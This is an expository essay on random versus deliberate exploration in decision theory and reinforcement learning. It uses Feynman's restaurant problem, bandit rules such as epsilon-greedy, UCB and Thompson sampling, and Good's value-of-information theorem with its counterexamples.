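# Random and deliberate exploration: whether an agent must act randomly to improve on what its utility function picks out

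## The claim and four things it can mean

In decision theory, exploration means taking an option other than the one that looks best now, in order to find or learn something. An agent is anything that chooses, such as a person, an animal or a program. Its utility function ranks outcomes numerically by how much it wants them. If an agent always takes the option that looks best by its utility function, it may repeat that option forever and never find a better one. Some people conclude that it must sometimes act at random. Others think it can explore on purpose, because learning helps it get outcomes that its existing utility function ranks higher.

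In March 2016, an online reading group on the philosophy of value happened upon this dispute and stated it rather neatly, though mathematicians had already worked on the underlying problem for decades. One participant brought up *The Neuroscience of Desire*, a blog post that surveys research on how brains value options and choose between them. According to the post, many of the neurons involved behave partly at random. When two options have similar value for a person, the neurons that represent them fire at similar rates, and the person sometimes ends up with the option they want less. The participant asked how anyone could see this as anything but a flaw.

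Someone else replied that choosing at random adds variety, which is good when the best options are close in utility. The critic answered that you may well be wrong about utilities, but that this is no reason to choose at random.

The defender of noise and the critic were partly discussing different cases. The defender had in mind a person who is unsure what the options are worth, and gave an example of four options with uncertain payoffs. The critic had in mind a brain that trusts its own estimates, knows which option it wants most, and then takes another. The defender also guessed that the noise might be evolution's crude approximation of an agent that weighs what it could learn. In a related argument, *Emotion and reasoning in human decision making* (2019) traces the randomness of human choice to randomness in the timing of neurons' firing, and argues that it brings an evolutionary advantage.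 Even if it does, natural selection may keep a simple mechanism because nothing better was available. The critic can therefore grant the advantage and still ask whether an agent that can reason about its own ignorance has any use for the noise.

### The vocabulary, at a restaurant table

In the late 1970s, the physicist Richard Feynman was having lunch at a Thai restaurant in California with his friend Ralph Leighton, who could not decide whether to order his favourite dish, the ginger chicken, or try something new that might be even better. Feynman solved the problem mathematically on paper but never published the result. Christian, Russek and Griffiths (2026), in *Resolving Feynman's restaurant problem reveals optimal solutions and human strategies*, deciphered his notes and proved the solution correct. Their version uses restaurants instead of dishes, but the problem is the same.

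Each dish has a fixed value between 0 and 1, which the diner learns when she first tastes it. She will eat a known number of meals and wants the largest possible total value.

Her utility function makes a meal of value 0.9 better for her than a meal of value 0.6. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) explains that a utility function assigns a real number to every consequence, with higher numbers for consequences that the person prefers. The choice of scale is a convention, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. A consequence includes every fact about the situation that matters to the person, so "a burnt steak" comes closer to being a consequence than "steak" does.

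Before she tastes anything, the diner has some idea of how good an untried dish is likely to be. This is her prior: the probabilities she gives to the ways the world might be before she sees new evidence. In Feynman's problem every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The expected utility of an option is its average utility, which she gets by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results:

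EU(a) = p(E₁)·u(x₁) + p(E₂)·u(x₂) + … + p(Eₖ)·u(xₖ)

Here a is the option, the E's are the ways the world might be, and each x is what she gets from the option if the matching E is true. Under Feynman's prior, the average for an untried dish is 0.5.

Suppose the ginger chicken has turned out to be worth 0.6. Since 0.6 beats 0.5, the chicken is the greedy choice, the option that looks best now, ignoring what a trial would teach. Ordering anything new is exploration. Whether exploration makes sense depends on what comes afterwards. *Modeling Human Decision-making in Generalized Gaussian Multi-armed Bandits* (2013) uses a similar example, a menu of familiar and completely new dishes, and notes that discovering a new favourite is worth more to a diner who will come back many times.

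With four meals left, four plates of ginger chicken give a total of 2.4. The diner could instead try one new dish and then order whichever of the two is better for the other three meals. The new dish is worth 0.5 on average. It has a 0.6 probability of being worse than the chicken, in which case she goes back to the chicken, worth 0.6, and a 0.4 probability of being better, in which case its average value is 0.8. Each of the last three meals is therefore worth 0.68 on average, and the plan gives an average total of 2.54.

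She has just compared two plans. Such a plan is a policy if it specifies what to do after every possible history of observations. Under Feynman's policy, she keeps trying new dishes until the best so far is worth more than √n/(√n + 1), where n is the number of meals left, and then orders that dish for the rest of the stay. The threshold is 3/4 with nine meals left, 2/3 with four, and 1/2 at the last meal, when she can no longer use anything she learns.

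The model leaves out some things that affect what people order. Christian and his co-authors mention satiety and the pull of novelty, and in Scientific American's *How math can help you decide what to order for dinner* Christian adds boredom. Boredom matters to what the reading group calls "variety", because a diner who tires of ginger chicken wants a change for its own sake. That desire is part of her utility function, and if it is strong enough, the new dish is her greedy choice. The question of exploration arises only when the new dish might lead to something better or teach her something.

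### Wanting and estimating

Much of the confusion in this subject comes from treating a utility function and an estimate of an option's utility as the same thing. *Learning What to Want* retells a well-known example that shows the difference. A diner sees a menu with only salmon and steak, forms a low opinion of the chef, and decides on the salmon, because a bad cook may burn a steak. Then the waiter mentions that the special is frog legs. A kitchen that serves them probably has a capable chef, so the diner orders the steak.

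He has always preferred a well-cooked steak to salmon, and salmon to a burnt steak. He changed only his estimate of how likely the steak was to be well cooked. An observer who saw only the two orders might conclude that his preferences had reversed.

Researchers on bandit problems also distinguish an option's true average payoff from the agent's estimate of it. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among options whose average payoffs are unknown, and it learns about them only by trying them. *A k-armed Bandit Problem*, a set of study notes on machine learning, writes q*(a) for the true average payoff of option a and Qₜ(a) for the agent's estimate of it at time t. A greedy agent takes the option with the highest Qₜ. It can do badly whenever Qₜ and q* differ, even if its utility function has no flaws. One taste is enough to correct the estimate in Feynman's problem, but payoffs in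 a bandit problem vary around the average, so one bad result is only weak evidence that an option is bad.

It hardly matters for this distinction whether utilities are real quantities in anyone's head. Many economists treat a utility function as only a convenient way to represent preferences, while others think it measures something real, such as strength of desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes theorems on which a person whose preferences among gambles satisfy certain axioms has both a utility function and a probability function, and the preferences fix each of them (the utility function up to the choice of scale). So the two functions remain separate even if utility only represents preferences. The reading-group critic's complaint also requires that a person can have wants they fail to act on, so an observer who reads preferences directly off each single choice could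 not state it.

### Four reasons she would never have ordered it

Suppose a waiter brings a diner the wrong dish, and it turns out to be better than anything she would have ordered. Stories like this make random choice seem necessary because, people say, her utility function would never have picked out that dish.

A utility function alone doesn't determine what the diner chooses. She has a list of options in mind, assigns probabilities and utilities to the possible outcomes of each, and then searches, more or less thoroughly, for the option with the highest expected utility. She can miss a good dish because it isn't on her list, because the probabilities or utilities she assigns lead her to rank it too low, or because her search isn't thorough enough.

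She may have misjudged the dish. Suppose the plate is a jungle curry, which she has seen on the menu many times and valued at about 0.3, but which is actually worth 0.9 to her. She already preferred a 0.9 meal to a 0.6 meal, and one mouthful corrects her estimate of the curry without changing that preference. She would have ordered it if someone she trusts had told her how much she would enjoy it. Her mistake need not come from carelessness, since a diner with Feynman's prior who values an untried dish at 0.5 has calculated correctly even if she would have found it to be worth 0.9.

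Or perhaps her search never reached the better dish. Suppose guests compose their own bowl from eight parts, with five choices for each, which makes 390,625 possible bowls. Suppose also that she can judge any bowl perfectly from its recipe, so she would learn nothing by tasting it. She starts from last week's bowl, considers changing one part at a time, keeps each change that helps, and stops when no single change does. She has reached a local optimum, an option better than all those close to it but worse than some far away. The wrong plate is another guest's bowl, which differs from hers in three parts. She holds no false belief about it, because she never considered it. If she saw the recipe, she would immediately rank it first by the utility function she came in with.

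The same problem can arise when the agent chooses among policies. *Modeling Human Decision-making in Generalized Gaussian Multi-armed Bandits* points out that the size of such planning problems often grows exponentially with the number of situations to plan for, so problems of any significant size generally cannot be solved exactly. An agent with a sound utility function and a sensible prior may still fail to find the policy that is best given both.

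It is also possible that she had not thought of the plate at all. The cooks make themselves a fish soup that is not on the menu, and it has never crossed her mind that a guest could ask for it. This differs from the bowls. Given enough time, a patient search through all 390,625 recipes would have come to the neighbour's bowl, but no amount of patience with the printed menu leads to the soup. Her prior has no entry for it either, so she has no estimate that could be too low. Yet as soon as the waiter mentions it, she can rank it by what she already wants from a dinner. (The case would be murkier if the soup offered something to which her wants had never applied. Then she might have to extend her utility function before she could use it.)

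In all of these stories, the diner is glad she had the dish, judged by the utility function she already has. Her utility function can also change while her estimate of a dish stays the same. Suppose she turns down a tofu dish that she ranks near the bottom of the menu, because she knows exactly how dull it tastes and cares about nothing else in a dinner. Telling her the truth about its flavour couldn't have changed her mind that night, because she already knew it. Some years later she has come to care about how farm animals live, and by her new ranking the tofu was the best dish on the menu. Acquiring a taste for something bitter would be another example.

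For this way of missing an outcome, one also has to say which utility function makes the outcome better. The curry, the bowl and the soup were better for her by the utility function she had at the time, but the tofu was better by her later one. People's later rankings are not always improvements, so calling her later utility function itself better takes a standard other than those two functions. Ordinary decision theory does not supply one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes the theory as a minimal account of rationality that covers how a person's attitudes fit together and sets aside which desires are appropriate.

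## How random exploration differs from deliberate exploration

The diner who undervalued the jungle curry would have discovered her mistake sooner if something had made her order a dish that didn't look best to her. This could have been a coin toss, a habit of ordering something new on every tenth visit, or a calculation like Feynman's. An observer would see much the same behavior in each case, and people tend to call all three random.

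### What "random" can mean

In the strictest sense, an event is random if nothing beforehand determines how it turns out. On the usual reading of quantum physics, the moment when a radioactive atom decays is random in this sense, so if a diner used a Geiger counter to pick her dinner, her choice would be too.

If she uses an app on her phone instead, her order is probably determined. Many such apps run a pseudo-random program, which computes a long sequence of numbers that look patternless from a starting number (the seed). The same seed always gives the same sequence. The app is as useful as the Geiger counter for finding good dishes, because the quality of the curry doesn't depend on the seed.

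Someone who knew the seed could predict every one of her orders, but the waiter can't predict any, so unpredictability depends on who is predicting. A diner who follows Feynman's rule exactly, without any program, will also surprise a waiter who doesn't know how many meals she has left. Psychologists are in the waiter's position when they fit a model to people's choices and count whatever it fails to predict as noise. Some of that noise may be regular behaviour that the model is too simple to capture. Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Random Exploration is Random* before testing more flexible models on human choices.

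People also call a trial random when it is blind, meaning that the agent picks it without knowing which trials are more likely to succeed. A diner who works her way down the menu in printed order chooses blindly in this sense, although her choices are predictable and involve no chance. The psychologist Donald Campbell argued that discovery needs variation that is blind in this sense, which doesn't require chance. A chance draw also need not be blind, since the diner could draw a dish at random with the odds weighted towards those her friends have praised.

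In its weakest sense, "random exploration" means only that the agent didn't take the option that looked best. Feynman's diner does this by calculation when she passes over a chicken worth 0.6 for a new dish worth 0.5 on average. A diner who draws a dish out of a hat may well draw the chicken, which is the greedy choice, even though she chose at random.

An agent that keeps repeating one option will never try another unless something makes it depart from the greedy choice or changes its estimates. This supports the claim that an agent must act randomly only in its weakest sense, though it makes the claim sound obvious. A separate argument is needed to show that the agent needs chance or must choose blindly.

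### The usual rules, sorted by two questions

Standard exploration rules differ in whether a random draw determines what the agent tries and whether the agent uses what it knows about its own uncertainty.

Suppose each dish has a fixed chance, unknown to the diner, of being good (worth 1) rather than bad (worth 0). The chicken was good 30 of the 50 times she ordered it, the noodles 20 of 50, and the curry 2 of 5. Her estimates, written Q, are 0.6 for the chicken and 0.4 for each of the others, but she knows much less about the curry than about the noodles.

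Under epsilon-greedy exploration, she orders the dish with the highest estimate with probability 1 − ε. With probability ε, she picks a dish at random from the whole menu, with each dish equally likely. If ε is 0.1 and these are the only three dishes, she orders the curry at about 3.3 percent of her meals and the noodles equally often.

One weakness of this rule, according to the textbook section *Exploration and Exploitation*, is that it treats all dishes except the best alike, however promising or hopeless they look. Softmax makes the odds depend on the estimates:

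P(a) = e^(Q(a)/τ) / [e^(Q(a₁)/τ) + … + e^(Q(aₖ)/τ)]

The number τ is the temperature. At a high temperature she orders all dishes almost equally often, and as it falls towards zero she approaches the greedy choice. With τ at 0.1 she orders the chicken at about 79 percent of her meals and each of the other two at just under 11 percent. The curry and the noodles are equally likely, even though another plate of noodles would teach her very little.

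A rule based on upper confidence bounds does distinguish them. The diner gives each dish its estimate plus a bonus that is larger the less often she has tried it, and orders the dish with the highest total. In the version that goes by the name UCB1, for payoffs between 0 and 1, the total is

Q(a) + √(2 ln N / n(a))

where N is the number of meals so far and n(a) the number of times she has had dish a. After 105 meals this gives 1.03 for the chicken, 0.83 for the noodles and 1.76 for the curry. She orders the curry, and no chance enters into it. If it keeps disappointing her, its bonus shrinks and she goes back to the chicken.

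Thompson sampling uses the same uncertainty but adds randomness. The diner's beliefs about each dish form a probability distribution over its true success rate. She draws one success rate at random from each distribution and orders the dish with the highest draw. If she initially thought every success rate equally likely, she now orders the curry about one time in five and the noodles fewer than three times in a hundred.

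Scheduled exploration uses neither random draws nor estimates of uncertainty. For example, a diner might try the next dish on the menu on visits 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, starting over when she reaches the end, and order the dish she currently rates highest on all other visits. She keeps returning to every dish indefinitely, although these trials make up only about 1/√T of her first T visits.

| Rule | How the agent chooses | Chance draw? | Uses its own uncertainty? |
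|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | Usually the best estimate, otherwise any option with equal odds | Yes | No |
| Softmax | Better estimates get better odds | Yes | No |
| Thompson sampling | Draws a plausible value for each option and takes the highest | Yes | Yes |
| Upper confidence bounds | Takes the highest estimate after adding a bonus for few trials | No | Yes |
| Scheduled exploration | Makes trials at fixed times in a fixed order | No | No |

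Machine learning has a shorter classification, which *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adopts from Sebastian Thrun's 1992 work. In undirected exploration, the agent picks its trials at random, without using any knowledge specific to exploring. In directed exploration, it uses what it has learned so far to guide its trials. This classification combines the question of whether the agent chooses by chance with the question of whether it uses what it has learned. A fixed timetable therefore fits neither category well, because it is no better informed than epsilon-greedy but involves no chance.

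Thompson sampling complicates the distinction. It is random exploration, because a random draw decides what the diner orders, but the odds come from her beliefs. She orders each dish with the probability she assigns to its being the best on the menu, so she rarely orders a dish that she has tried fifty times and found mediocre.

This rule still doesn't choose a trial for what she can learn from it. At her last meal she can't use anything she learns, but she would still order the curry one time in five. UCB1 does even worse, because its formula counts the meals she has eaten but not the meals she has left, so on the last evening she would certainly order the curry. A fully deliberate diner would work out what a trial is worth given how many meals are left, as Feynman did.

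### The corridor

Trying a dish at a restaurant takes one order. Random and deliberate exploration differ much more when a discovery takes many steps in a row and no step earns a reward by itself. For example, suppose a corridor has 20 pairs of doors. In each pair, one door leads on and the other sends the agent back to the entrance to start a new attempt. The right doors stay the same across attempts. The only reward lies beyond the last pair, and the agent gets no hints.

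An agent that tosses a coin at each of 20 pairs of doors gets through with probability (1/2)²⁰, or once in 1,048,576 attempts on average. It will succeed given unlimited time, so the only objection is that it is slow, but every additional pair doubles the expected wait, which exceeds a quadrillion attempts with 50 pairs. Epsilon-greedy exploration is no faster, because the agent's estimates are all equal until its first success and give it no reason to prefer either door.

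Now suppose the agent keeps track of the doors it has tried. It goes through the doors it knows are right until it reaches a pair it hasn't solved, then tries either door. If that ends the attempt, it knows the other door is right. It fails at most once per pair, so it reaches the reward by the 21st attempt at the latest, and on the 11th on average. The agent only needs to recognise where it is and remember what happened there, provided the corridor doesn't change.

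The second agent gains this much because it uses what it has already seen, not because it avoids chance. It can toss a coin too, and at a pair it hasn't solved, a toss is as good a way to pick a door as any. The first agent loses time by tossing at pairs where it has already seen the answer. An agent that doesn't use chance is also slow if it ignores where each attempt ended. If it works through all 1,048,576 sequences of doors in a fixed order, it never repeats one, but it still needs about 524,000 attempts on average.

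Thrun and Moller similarly criticized learning programs that start with a phase of random action. Such a program wastes much of its time in regions it has already explored well, while others remain poorly explored. They remark that a child who learned this way would burn itself again and again.

### When the agent can turn back

The corridor is unusually harsh because a single mistake ends the attempt. Whitehead (1991) proved a result about environments in which the agent can undo every move. He analysed Q-learning, a method in which the agent keeps an estimate of the long-run reward for each move in each place. After a move, it corrects the estimate for that move using the reward it got and the best estimate available in the place it reached. If all the estimates start at zero and only the goal gives a reward, no estimate changes until the agent first reaches the goal, so it walks at random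 until then.

Whitehead assumed that each move always has the same effect and that every place, except at the outer edge, offers the same mix of moves towards the goal, away from it and sideways. The walk's expected time then depends on P₊, the fraction of distance-changing moves that lead away from the goal. If P₊ is above one half, the expected time grows exponentially with the greatest possible distance from the goal, with base P₊/(1 − P₊). If P₊ is one half, the time grows linearly, and if P₊ is lower, it grows more slowly than that.

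Even a slight bias away from the goal can make the search impractically long. With P₊ at 0.55, the base is 11/9, and (11/9)¹⁰⁰ is about 500 million. Whitehead thought that P₊ probably exceeds one half in many interesting problems. For instance, a robot that fits engine parts together at random will far more often do something useless or harmful than bring the engine closer to completion. He also showed that the exponential growth disappears if a critic tells the learner, even occasionally, whether its last move was right.

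Random walking can be adequate when moves towards and away from the goal balance. In *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient*, Liu and Brunskill (2018) looked for structural properties of a problem that make random exploration work well, and their examples include grid worlds with locally symmetric moves. This helps to explain why crude random exploration has worked in many applications despite the discouraging theorems.

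Whitehead's agent was also held back by its combination of rewards and starting estimates, which is easy to change. *Exploration with and without a Map* (Koenig and Simmons, 1993) considers a Q-learner that receives a reward of −1 for every step instead of a reward at the end. Its estimates still start at zero. Any move it has tried now has a negative estimate, so an untried move, still at zero, looks better. The agent always takes the move with the highest estimate and can break ties by any rule, so it doesn't need to act randomly. If each move always has the same effect from a given place, and every place can be reached from every other, the agent finds the goal within a number of steps of order n³, where n is the number of places. Koenig and Simmons's *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* presents this as an answer to the earlier exponential results, which can be avoided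 with a simple change to the task's representation or the starting estimates.

This agent is greedy, since it always chooses the move it estimates to be best. It explores because its estimates of untried moves are too high. This method works less well when payoffs vary. The textbook section notes that a good option can give a bad result early on, which lowers its estimate so much that a greedy agent never tries it again.

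Koenig and Simmons show that no agent that starts without a map can improve on the order of n³ steps in the worst case over all such spaces. But in particular spaces, building a map along the way helps, because the agent can take the shortest known route to its next untried move instead of wandering through familiar places. In one family of spaces, this agent never needs more than the order of n² steps, while an agent that doesn't build a map can need the order of n³.

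*Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) reports path-finding experiments in which Q-learning ran more slowly the more randomness it included. When the outcome of each move was certain, ε = 0 (no random moves) was often the best setting for finding one optimal path. Randomness helped when the aim was to learn the correct values for all places, including those far from the best path, and ε = 0.9 was then the fastest setting that worked consistently. A systematic search, a version of Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm for an agent without a map, used 22.88 times fewer actions on average than even the greedy learner.

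Greedy agents can also explore without being designed to. In *Depth and nonlinearity induce implicit exploration for RL*, Dauparas, Tomioka and Hofmann trained purely greedy Q-learners that used a neural network to estimate values. On several standard tasks, including getting a car up a hill, these learners did at least as well as epsilon-greedy ones. The researchers attribute the effect to the network's depth and type of nonlinearity. The greedy learners explored without choosing actions at random or deliberating about what to learn.

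However, favouring untried moves does not always make exploration faster when moves have uncertain effects. Carden and Walker (2019), in *Exploration Using Without-Replacement Sampling of Actions Is Sometimes Inferior*, compared drawing moves uniformly with balanced wandering, in which the agent picks at random among the moves it has tried least often in its present place. They proved that balanced wandering is always at least as fast when there are only two places, a start and a goal, but found counterexamples with three or more. The move most likely to reach the goal can also be the one most likely to leave the agent where it is. After such a failure, the agent should repeat the move, but balanced wandering forces it to try a worse one.

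The two rules can perform almost equally well. In a small case of the counterexample, one move reaches the goal with probability 0.995 and otherwise leaves the agent at the start. The other reaches it with probability 0.99 and otherwise leads to a third place, where both moves succeed with probability 0.99. The rules then differ by less than a hundred-thousandth of a step on average. So although the counterexample refutes the general claim about untried moves, it gives little reason to prefer blind drawing in practice.

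### One draw for a whole attempt

Thompson sampling, which picks a dish by drawing from the diner's beliefs, also has a version for problems like the corridor, where it matters a great deal how long the agent keeps each draw. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) explains this with a boat that starts in the top left corner of a grid of N by N cells. Each move takes the boat one row down and one column to the left or right, and in each cell the agent must learn which of two controls moves it right. The agent can open a chest in the bottom right corner only by moving right N times in succession. The chest is equally likely to contain a treasure worth 1 or a bomb worth −1, and each move to the right gives a reward of −0.01/N.

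A greedy agent has no reason to go to the chest, since the chest is worth zero on average and the trip carries a penalty. An agent that considers only what it will learn from its next move stops almost as early. Once it knows which control means "right" in the first cell, it would incur a penalty and learn nothing immediately by pressing it again. So an agent that chooses its trials for their information can still fail if it looks only one move ahead. Osband and colleagues use the term "deep exploration" for exploration that considers what a move will let the agent learn later.

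An agent that adds random errors to its greedy choice has an expected wait that grows like 2ᴺ, as in the corridor. An optimistic agent assumes the chest holds treasure until it has seen otherwise, so it moves right wherever it knows how and learns the best policy within N attempts.

Osband and colleagues propose a method between these. Before each attempt, the agent draws one complete set of values that is plausible given everything it has seen, then acts greedily on those values until the attempt ends. In about half the attempts, the draw includes a treasure, and the agent heads straight for the chest, as the optimist would. It is expected to learn the best policy within 2N attempts.

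This would not work if the agent redrew at every step. Even an agent that already knew all the controls would then have to draw "treasure" N times in a row to reach the chest, which for N = 20 happens about once in a million attempts. With one draw per attempt, it would reach the chest half the time. Osband and colleagues make this criticism of a 1998 method that drew new plausible values at every step.

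As they acknowledge, the random draw gains nothing over optimism in the boat example, and it takes up to twice as long. They use it because suitably optimistic values are hard to work out in large problems, whereas an agent can get a plausible random set by adding noise to its data and fitting its estimates to the result. They don't claim that the method is optimal, but the optimal plan is too hard to compute in problems of practical size. They prove that, for problems with a finite list of places and moves and averaged over a particular prior, the agent's total loss compared with the best policy grows roughly as the square root of the number of attempts.

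Optimistic exploration can be very slow when paths are deep. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) argues that an optimistic agent has to keep visiting each inferior branch until its upper bound for that branch drops below the true value of the best path.

### Aiming the draws

Thompson sampling has a similar problem when there are more options than the agent could ever try. Suppose a menu has 900 untried dishes, each with a success rate that could be anything from 0 to 1, and a diner has already found a dish that succeeds 86 percent of the time. At every meal she draws a value for each untried dish, and on average more than a hundred of the draws exceed 0.86. She will keep ordering new dishes for a very long time, although few of them can be much better than the one she has found.

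*Delightful Exploration* (Osband, 2026) proposes a rule for this situation that keeps the basic structure of epsilon-greedy. With probability 1 − ε, the agent follows its usual, nearly greedy policy. Otherwise, it considers exploring. It computes each option's expected improvement, the average amount by which the option might beat the current best, counting zero where it is worse. It then multiplies this by a measure of how unlikely its usual policy was to choose that option. Only options whose product reaches a fixed threshold are eligible, and the agent picks one of them at random, favoring those with higher products. If no option is eligible, it follows its usual policy.

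With the settings in Osband's experiments, the cut-off is about 0.86 if the success rates of untried options are equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1. Once the agent's best estimate is higher than that, it tries nothing new, no matter how many untried options there are.

Osband compared this rule with Thompson sampling and with an epsilon-greedy agent whose ε shrank on the same timetable. Over 1,000 rounds with 10 options, the rule did about as well as Thompson sampling. With 1,000 options, it lost much less than the other two. In a version of the boat problem, it matched or outperformed a method that draws a complete model of the world before each attempt. Epsilon-greedy quickly fell behind as the grid grew.

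The comparison with epsilon-greedy is the most informative for the dispute about randomness, because both agents drew at random and were equally likely to consider a trial in any given round. Epsilon-greedy then drew from all the options, while Osband's agent drew only from those that might be worth trying and kept to its usual policy when there were none. Its advantage therefore came from choosing which options to try and skipping those that promised too little. The evidence for the rule itself is more limited, because the tests are Osband's own, use small artificial problems with payoffs on similar scales, and rely on a price he sets by hand. He describes the fixed-price rule as a heuristic for limited budgets, and proving a full bound on its losses when payoffs are noisy remains an open problem.

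## Exploring on purpose with a fixed utility function

Feynman's diner explores without choosing at random or changing what she wants from a meal. She compares policies, which are plans for the whole stay, and picks the one with the highest expected total utility. An agent that always takes the option its utility function ranks highest can therefore explore if its options are policies. The highest-ranked policy may well begin with a dish that looks worse than the familiar chicken, which the agent would order forever if it ranked only single meals.

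Icard (2019) observes in *Why Be Random?* that it may be worth sacrificing one meal to improve many later ones. The value of information is the gain in expected utility from being able to choose after learning something. A trial is worth making when this gain exceeds what the agent gives up at the trial meal.

*On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes how much information increases expected utility from the most a person should pay for it. The two can differ for someone who dislikes risk. The increase in expected utility is the relevant measure here, because the payoffs and what is given up to run trials are already in units of utility.

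### Why free evidence never lowers expected utility

In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good published a note proving that if making an observation doesn't itself reduce your utility, observing before you choose has at least as high an expected utility as choosing now. Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* illustrates this with an example. Horses A and B race tomorrow, and you think they are equally likely to win. You can bet on one of them, gaining $1 if it wins and losing $2 if it doesn't, or you can stay out. Before deciding, you can listen to an accurate weather forecast. You think rain and sunshine are equally likely, and that A has a 3/4 chance of winning in rain and B has a 3/4 chance in sunshine.

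| | If it rains | If the sun shines | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on A | 0.25 | −1.25 | −0.50 |
| Bet on B | −1.25 | 0.25 | −0.50 |
| No bet | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best choice for each forecast | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If you choose now, you have to pick one of the first three rows, and the best average you can get is 0. If you hear the forecast first, you can take the best entry in each column, which gives an average of 0.25. The value of the forecast is the difference, 0.25.

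The general proof is hardly longer. Write p(e) for the probability of learning e, and EU(a | e) for the expected utility of option a once you have learned e. Then

EU(choose now) = maxₐ Σₑ p(e)·EU(a | e)

EU(look first) = Σₑ p(e)·maxₐ EU(a | e)

As Schwarz puts it in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, choosing now gives the maximum of an average, while looking first gives the average of the maxima. The average of the maxima can't be smaller, because the best entry in each column is at least as high as the entry in the row you would have picked without looking. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government that can set a different tax regime in each state. By its own measure, that government must do at least as well as it would with a single national regime, since it could choose the same regime everywhere.

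The two quantities are equal only if one option is best whatever you learn. So evidence has no value for a decision it can't change. The theorem is also only about expectations. If you follow the forecast, you will lose $2 a quarter of the time, when staying out would have lost you nothing.

*Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces this argument through several writers before Good, including Frank Ramsey, who sketched a version in two unpublished pages. Hosiasson's 1931 version is closer to the problem of exploration than Good's because she considered a series of bets. She showed that a bettor who starts with more evidence has a total expected gain over the series at least as high as one who starts with less. In a series, the bettor can use the same knowledge repeatedly, which is what makes a trial worthwhile even when it involves a large initial loss.

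Good's result also holds when the evidence is uncertain, as when a diner with a slight cold tastes a dish and concludes only that she probably likes it. Graves showed this in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (1989). Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, shows that the theorem holds however the agent's beliefs change, as long as she regards the coming change as genuine learning. This implies that, averaged over everything she might come to believe, her later probabilities equal her present ones.

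### What the theorem assumes

Even so, Good's theorem has some conditions that matter for exploration. The observation must not require money, time or giving up other opportunities. It also must not change the thing observed or the options that remain afterwards. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure that it is. A diner who tests a dish by eating the kitchen's last portion also uses up what she is testing. In one of Schwarz's examples, a reader would enjoy a crime novel more than a biography, but looking up who the villain is spoils the novel, so she ends up with the biography.

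The proof also assumes the agent is certain that she will respond rationally to what she learns, by conditioning her probabilities on the evidence and then choosing the option with the highest expected utility. Neth argues that nobody should be completely certain of this. Suppose a charming stranger at the racetrack offers an opinion on the horses. If you think the stranger might talk you into a foolish bet, you may maximise expected utility by refusing to listen, even if you would in fact have reacted sensibly. Neth considers only learning that leaves the utility function unchanged.

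A more surprising condition is that the things the agent might learn don't overlap. Ahmed and Salow describe an unmarked clock whose single hand points in one of 60 directions. From a glance, you can tell the direction only to within one place. If the hand points at 53, you learn that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so you wrongly become fairly confident that the number is even. If the hand points at an even number, you wrongly become fairly confident that it is odd. Suppose you can bet on "odd" or "even", with each bet costing 60 cents and paying a dollar if it wins. Before looking, you should decline both bets, but after a glance you would buy the one that loses.

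The example works only if you can receive evidence without knowing exactly which evidence you received. Otherwise you could work out that the hand must be at 53, since that is the only position from which you would learn "52, 53 or 54". Ahmed and Salow admit that this is controversial, but they argue that a supposed platitude shouldn't depend on whether such evidence is possible.

Other counterexamples involve someone who has predicted the agent's behaviour. In one of Schwarz's cases, a psychologist has predicted which of two boxes you would take if you had no evidence about them, and has put a dollar in that box. A friend who saw this gives you a note about which box has the dollar, and you are 90 percent confident that the note is right. If you ignore it, you are sure to get the dollar. If you read it, you will follow it, and your expected winnings are only 90 cents. Schwarz assumes causal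 decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it would bring about.

The theorem also fails in evidential decision theory, which evaluates an act by how good the news of having chosen it would be. Skyrms's example is a version of Newcomb's problem in which an opaque box contains $1,000,000 if a good predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if she expected you to take a visible $1,000 as well. The predictor is equally reliable about people who accept a free look inside. An evidential decision theorist will presumably refuse to look, because he knows that he would then take both boxes whatever he saw, and that this would be evidence that the opaque box is empty.

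Ordinary bandit problems avoid most of these difficulties, because nobody predicts the agent's choices and trying an option doesn't change the payoffs. But they don't meet the condition that learning requires no sacrifice, since the agent can learn about another option only by giving up a turn with the one that looks best. Good's theorem still shows that the knowledge gained can't lower the expected value of her later choices, but not whether it makes up for the lost turn.

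### The four options

The defender of noise in the reading group gave an example with four options, whose estimated utilities were 10 ± 5 for A, 5 ± 10 for B, 3 ± 2 for C and −10 ± 30 for D. Each estimate gives the mean and standard deviation of a bell-shaped belief. The critic calculated the expected utilities for a single round and concluded that it would be irrational to choose anything but A, which is right if there is only one round. The defender replied that the game may last many rounds and the estimates can change, so it seemed reasonable to choose B sometimes and even D occasionally.

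Suppose the agent already knows that A is worth exactly 10, that one trial reveals an option's true value, and that she may make only one trial, in the first round. If the option turns out to be better than A, she switches to it for all later rounds. Otherwise she goes back to A. Her average gain in each later round is then

σφ(z) − (10 − μ)Φ(−z), with z = (10 − μ)/σ

where μ is the option's mean and σ its standard deviation. The number z says how many standard deviations the mean lies below 10. φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(−z) is the area of the tail beyond z, which is the probability that the option beats A. For D, z is 20/30, or about 0.667, and the gain is 30 × 0.3194 − 20 × 0.2525, or about 4.53.

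| Option | Probability that it beats A | Average gain per later round | Average cost of the trial | Later rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 31% | 1.98 | 5 | 3 |
| C | 0.02% | 0.0001 | 7 | About 60,000 |
| D | 25% | 4.53 | 20 | 5 |

The gains are all positive, as Good's theorem requires, but C's is so small that hardly any agent would live long enough to make up what it lost by trying C. C's mean of 3 isn't much worse than B's mean of 5, but the agent is already fairly sure what C is worth, so trying it would teach the agent little.

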